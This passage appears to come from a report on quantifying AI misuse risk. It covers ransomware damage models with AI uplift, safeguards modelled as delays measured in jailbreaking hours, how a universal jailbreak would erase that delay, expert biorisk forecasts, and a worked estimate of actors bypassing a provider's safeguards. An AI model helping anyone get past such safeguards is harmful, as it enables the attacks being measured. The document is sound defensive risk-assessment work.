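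The researchers first estimated a baseline in which AI gives attackers little or no help. Their most detailed example covers ransomware groups of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized companies through flaws in software exposed to the internet.

| Factor | Best estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | About 700 ransomware affiliates, narrowed by size, target and method |
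| Attempts per group per year | 200 | Staff time, past attacks and the income a group needs |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Chances of passing each stage of an attack |
| Damage per success | About $0.8 million | $650,000 for recovery, plus an average ransom of $165,000 that includes victims who pay nothing |

Multiplying these gives about $102 million a year. The 6.4 percent is the product of the chances of passing each stage, with stages taken from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, such as moving through the victim's network (65 percent) and encrypting its files (80 percent). The model treats finding a target and preparing tools as certain. The other nine stages are uncertain, and a chance of about 74 percent at each would give the same 6.4 percent.

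Success here is measured at the level of effect, meaning that the group has stolen and encrypted a victim's files. The researchers assume that about 30 percent of these victims pay, so roughly 1.9 percent of attempts reach the goal of payment. If the 200 attempts in a year are independent, a group still has a 98 percent chance of getting at least one payment.

The inputs being multiplied are not fully independent, because one way of estimating the number of attempts uses the success rate. Murray and colleagues divided about 35 successful past attacks per group per year by a success rate of 10 percent, which gives 350 attempts. With their final rate of 6.4 percent, the same calculation would give almost 550. They settled on 200 mainly because they doubted that ten people could manage many more.

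To account for AI, the researchers used two tests of hacking ability. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from schemes that pay people to report them. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

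Each expert gave 50 estimates for one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts. A computer simulation then repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both tests. No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios. The estimate fell slightly for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, but the researchers think this was partly because Claude gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline.

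The results are very uncertain. For ransomware against smaller companies, the middle 90 percent of the simulated results based on Claude's answers ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. The human experts expected much larger increases than Claude did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

Their model also assumes that attackers can use everything the AI can do, so it leaves out safeguards. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the chance that an actor gets this access, which would cover the first two of the five levels. The model leaves out new defenses too. Both omissions make the estimates too high, but AI has improved since October 2025, which could make them too low.

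### From testers' hours to yearly risk

Clymer and colleagues focus on the safeguards that Murray's model omits. Their example covers lone novices with less than $30,000. Expert testers first measure how many hours it takes to get past the safeguards for a given number of harmful requests. Other experts estimate how many novices try each year, how long they would keep trying, and how their chance of success grows with the time they spend.

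The model treats a safeguard as a delay. Let r be the number of requests a novice needs answered, Q the number an unprotected model would answer per day, and E(r) the time it takes to get past the safeguards for all of them. The novice makes the same progress as with an unprotected model, but later:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here p is the chance that a campaign succeeds within a given time. As an invented example, suppose a novice using an unprotected model makes 120 requests over 40 working days, at which point p is 10 percent. If getting past a model's safeguards adds two hours per request, the same work takes another 240 hours, or 30 eight-hour days. The novice then needs 70 days to reach a p of 10 percent.

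Suppose also that 20 out of 100 novices would keep going for 40 days, but only 5 would last 70. Counting only those who persist long enough, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from 2 to 0.5. Multiplying the expected number of successes per year by the damage per success gives the yearly risk. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the AI gives the uplift.

A universal jailbreak would undo most of this benefit. If finding one took 30 hours and every later request succeeded immediately, the delay would be about 4 days instead of 30 days, and most of the 20 novices would probably finish. A provider therefore needs to know both how long the first success takes and how the total hours grow with the number of requests.

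Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden failure of all safeguards. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, because novices needed time to make use of the model. A developer who could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would act in time. The researchers warn that this would not work for harms that need only a few requests.

Their approach is also a poor fit for state-backed groups. A salaried team won't give up just because a project takes 70 days instead of 40. If no team gives up, the safeguards delay success but barely reduce its probability, unless the delay makes a team miss a deadline.

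### Asking forecasters directly

Very rare events leave little past data, and experts may disagree about the stages. Forecasters can instead estimate the final probability directly. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the risk that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028.

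The median expert put the baseline at 0.3 percent a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. It fell to about 0.4 percent with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Because that estimate assumes both protections, it doesn't show how much AI safeguards would achieve alone.

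The fivefold increase is also not purely an estimate of AI's effect, because a forecaster may expect a world with such capable models to differ in other ways, such as having better laboratory automation. It would also take a long time to check the estimate against experience. Even if the true risk were 1.5 percent a year, there would be an 86 percent chance of ten years without such an epidemic, compared with 97 percent at the baseline rate.

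Smaller predictions, such as the result of a single trial, are easier to check. General forecasters predicted the results of the laboratory trial in which AI barely helped novices better than biosecurity and virology experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Subject knowledge alone therefore does not make someone's probability reliable. After the trial, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely, so they apparently regard laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles, which is consistent with the second method.

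### A worked estimate for two actors

Suppose a state-backed group and a lone actor each want to steal and use the design of a particular company's unreleased product within a year. Both plan to use a commercial AI model whose provider forbids this. All the numbers below are invented. Each input covers the whole campaign, including any returns after a ban, and assumes the actor has reached the previous level. The brackets give a plausible range for each input, and the next column shows how the final answer changes if only that input varies.

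| Level | State-backed group: input | Resulting chance of reaching the goal | Lone actor: input | Resulting chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 99% (90–100%) | 17–19% | 90% (70–100%) | 0.8–1.1% |
| Bypass | 90% (70–100%) | 15–21% | 60% (20–90%) | 0.3–1.5% |
| Assistance | 90% (70–100%) | 15–21% | 60% (30–90%) | 0.5–1.5% |
| Effect | 40% (20–70%) | 10–34% | 10% (2–30%) | 0.2–2.9% |
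| Goal | 60% (40–80%) | 13–26% | 30% (10–60%) | 0.3–1.9% |
| All five at their central values | | 19% | | 1.0% |

For both actors, the estimate is most sensitive to the chance of effect, which here means the chance that the actor copies files from the company. Better evidence about intrusions would therefore improve the estimate more than further tests of the model's refusals.

The errors could also go in the same direction. If all five inputs were at the bottom of their ranges, the state-backed group's chance would be 3.5 percent. If all five were at the top, the lone actor's chance would be 15 percent. The analyst can be fairly confident that the state-backed group is more likely to succeed, but not that it is 20 times as likely.

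So far the estimate covers only success with the model's help. Suppose the group would succeed 15 percent of the time without AI, and the lone actor 0.1 percent. If each relies on its own skills when the model gives no useful help, their overall chances of success are 22 percent and 1.0 percent. A perfect safeguard would cut the group's chance by about a third, to 15 percent, and the lone actor's by about nine-tenths, to 0.1 percent. The provider can therefore reduce the lone actor's chance by a much larger proportion, even though the group is the greater threat to this company.

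### Does the past apply to systems that change within months?

Past insurgencies and hacking may be a poor guide to systems whose abilities change quickly. In the data in Murray's paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20 percent of the Cybench tasks in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent later that year. But much of the data behind the baseline was two or three years old, partly because the researchers needed a period before attackers used AI widely. Past cases also can't include a kind of attack that nobody has tried.

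RAND's record of 89 wars may be long enough to give a fairly precise success rate for insurgents, but that rate is of little use for estimating the chances of a misuse campaign against an AI system if such campaigns succeed or fail for other reasons.

AI changes some stages of a campaign much faster than others, so an analyst can estimate them separately. Someone making a weapon still has to get materials, do the physical work and avoid the police, and an extortionist still needs a victim who will pay. The analyst can use past cases to estimate the chances of success at these slower-changing stages. For each new model, the analyst can run fresh tests to estimate how likely attackers are to bypass its safeguards and how likely they are to get help from it.

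In the worked example, suppose a new model has no effective safeguards and always gives useful help. The lone actor's chances of bypass and of assistance both rise to 100 percent, but the chance of reaching the goal with the model's help rises only from 1.0 to 2.7 percent, because the chances at the last two stages haven't changed. If the model can also carry out the intrusion and triples the chance of effect to 30 percent, that chance rises to 8.1 percent.

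Past rates are a better guide to some campaigns than to others. Where an AI agent can do the hacking itself, as in several disclosed cases, the chance that a campaign has an effect may change almost as fast as the model does, and old intrusion rates go out of date quickly. Physical work has probably changed less, although the only laboratory trial of novices used models from 2025. Detection falls somewhere in between, since attackers can use AI to hide and defenders can use it to look for them.

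Even the slower stages change over time. The ransom payment rate that Coveware reports, for example, has fallen sharply since 2019. An analyst should date each input and replace it when evidence shows that it has changed. The insurgency figures are most useful for general questions, such as how often violence makes a government give in, and least useful for predicting whether an AI agent can break into a network.

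### When a low rate still means great harm

A probability of success is not a measure of harm. The expected harm from a type of campaign is

number of campaigns × chance of success × harm per success

In Murray's baseline, ten ransomware groups each make 200 attempts a year. Fewer than 7 percent of these attempts succeed, but that amounts to about 128 successful attacks a year. In the worked example, ten state-backed campaigns would produce about two successes on average, while 2,000 lone actors would produce about 19, even though each has only a 1 percent chance of success.

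The success rate can fall while the harm grows. If AI attracts less capable people, the number of campaigns might rise from 100 to 1,000 while the success rate falls from 10 to 3 percent. Successes would then rise from 10 to 30, but a provider that watched only the rate would think the situation had improved.

A campaign that is very unlikely to succeed can also be a serious risk if one success would do enough harm. Suppose 100 groups a year try to start a deadly epidemic, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 percent a year. If a success would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is about 10,000 a year, although nobody would die in about 99 years out of 100. The Forecasting Research Institute's 1.5 percent would mean an average of at least 1,500 deaths a year, because its question covered only epidemics that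 kill more than 100,000 people.

Averages like these can hide how harm is distributed. A thousand frauds that each steal $10,000 cost the same as one attack that causes $10 million in damage, but a country may be able to absorb the frauds and not the attack. Murray and colleagues note that rare, very large losses can account for much of the expected damage, and that experts find them hard to estimate. They suggest decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a certain amount. For catastrophic misuse, that chance depends on the number of campaigns and each one's chance of success, so a provider also needs to estimate how many people are attempting it.
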